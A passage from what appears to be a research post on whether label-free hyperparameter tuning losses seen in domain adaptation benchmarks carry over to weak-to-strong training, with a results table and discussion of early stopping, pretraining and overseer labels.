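| CDAN | Adversarial | 67.4% | 62.1% | 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| MMD | Matching activations | 66.5% | 61.5% | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| ATDOC | Training on predicted labels | 66.2% | 64.5% | 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| MCD | Disagreement between classifiers | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.2 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| BSP | Limiting dominant features | 63.1% | 59.8% | 3.3 | 1.2 | −2.1 |

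Adversarial methods lost the most. These methods train a second network to tell the two kinds of data apart and reward the model for fooling it. They fell by 5 to 6 points, which erased nearly all of their gain over the original model. MCC lost only about a quarter of its gain.

The ranking changed mainly in the middle. The top three methods kept their places, while ATDOC rose from eighth to fourth and GVB fell from fourth to seventh. The average drop was 3.9 points, but a user would probably lose more, because matching each method with its best score required true labels.

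For the six methods that lost nearly all of their gain, or more than all of it, the best score available for tuning was accuracy on the source data. On DomainNet126, one of the three benchmarks in the average, this score ranked most checkpoints correctly but put the original model first, so tuning selected a model with no adaptation. Tuning the confidence loss's weight on weak labels could fail similarly, by selecting zero.

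Methods with small average losses could also lose much more on an unusual task. Musgrave and colleagues left one task, adapting from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, out of the averages because its results were so different. On that task, BNM and IM lost about 40 points with label-free tuning and scored less than half as much as the original model.

Researchers in these fields still often use true labels for tuning. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that most work on learning from examples with several candidate labels assumes a validation set with true labels, and it proposes ways to select models without one. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) compares its method, tuned without target labels, with published results selected as the best using true labels. It still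 reports an average lead of 12.4% on one benchmark of wildlife photographs. Unequal tuning is less of a problem here because it favours the competing methods.

### Which conclusions carry over

The size of the losses doesn't carry over directly to weak-to-strong training. Hand-written rules and weak supervisors both make systematic mistakes, but a model can learn a keyword rule exactly, while the OpenAI students were poor at copying their supervisors. Early stopping on weak labels achieved about a third of the possible gain in the OpenAI language experiments, while tuning on weak labels achieved almost none in those of Zhu and colleagues. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues tuned other settings too.

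A stronger student may lose more when weak labels are used to decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. Those with little pretraining fitted the weak labels faster than the true ones and struggled to beat the rules at any point. The fully pretrained model predicted the true labels better at first, then increasingly predicted the weak ones. More pretraining therefore produced a larger gain, but keeping it depended on stopping in time. In the OpenAI experiments, stopping based on weak labels hurt performance more when the student was much larger than its supervisor.

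Domain adaptation is a less direct comparison because the target data have no wrong labels to copy. Its label-free scores fail for other reasons, so we can't infer much about weak-label tuning from the losses in the table. But the scores could still be useful for weak-to-strong training. The best one for the top three methods in the table measures how well a model's predictions match natural clusters in its activations. Unlike agreement with weak labels, it wouldn't automatically penalize a student for correcting its supervisor. Scores based on confidence would be riskier for tuning the confidence loss, which raises confidence whether or not the student is right.

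The drops in accuracy can't be converted into an estimate of lost PGR either. The estimate would depend on the gap between supervisor and ceiling, and the drops might also change with that gap.

In weak-to-strong training too, methods can lose very different amounts of performance under the same tuning rule. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract the same amount from every published PGR, and the method that does best when tuned on true labels may not be the best one for an overseer who lacks them. The ranking of methods could also stay the same, as it largely did in domain adaptation, but researchers would have to check. The mismatch between papers and code is another reason for caution, since many weak-to-strong papers don't say which labels were used to choose hyperparameters.

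The advice to train on any available true labels applies only partly to weak-to-strong training. A capable student may need very few of them. Zhu and colleagues cite a prompting method that reached 85.9% on news topics with four labelled examples, while COSINE needed 20 for validation to reach 84.2%. If an overseer has true labels for tuning, a student trained directly on them is therefore a necessary baseline. But weak-to-strong training is meant for questions that people can't answer reliably, so an overseer can't buy more true labels as one can in weakly supervised learning.
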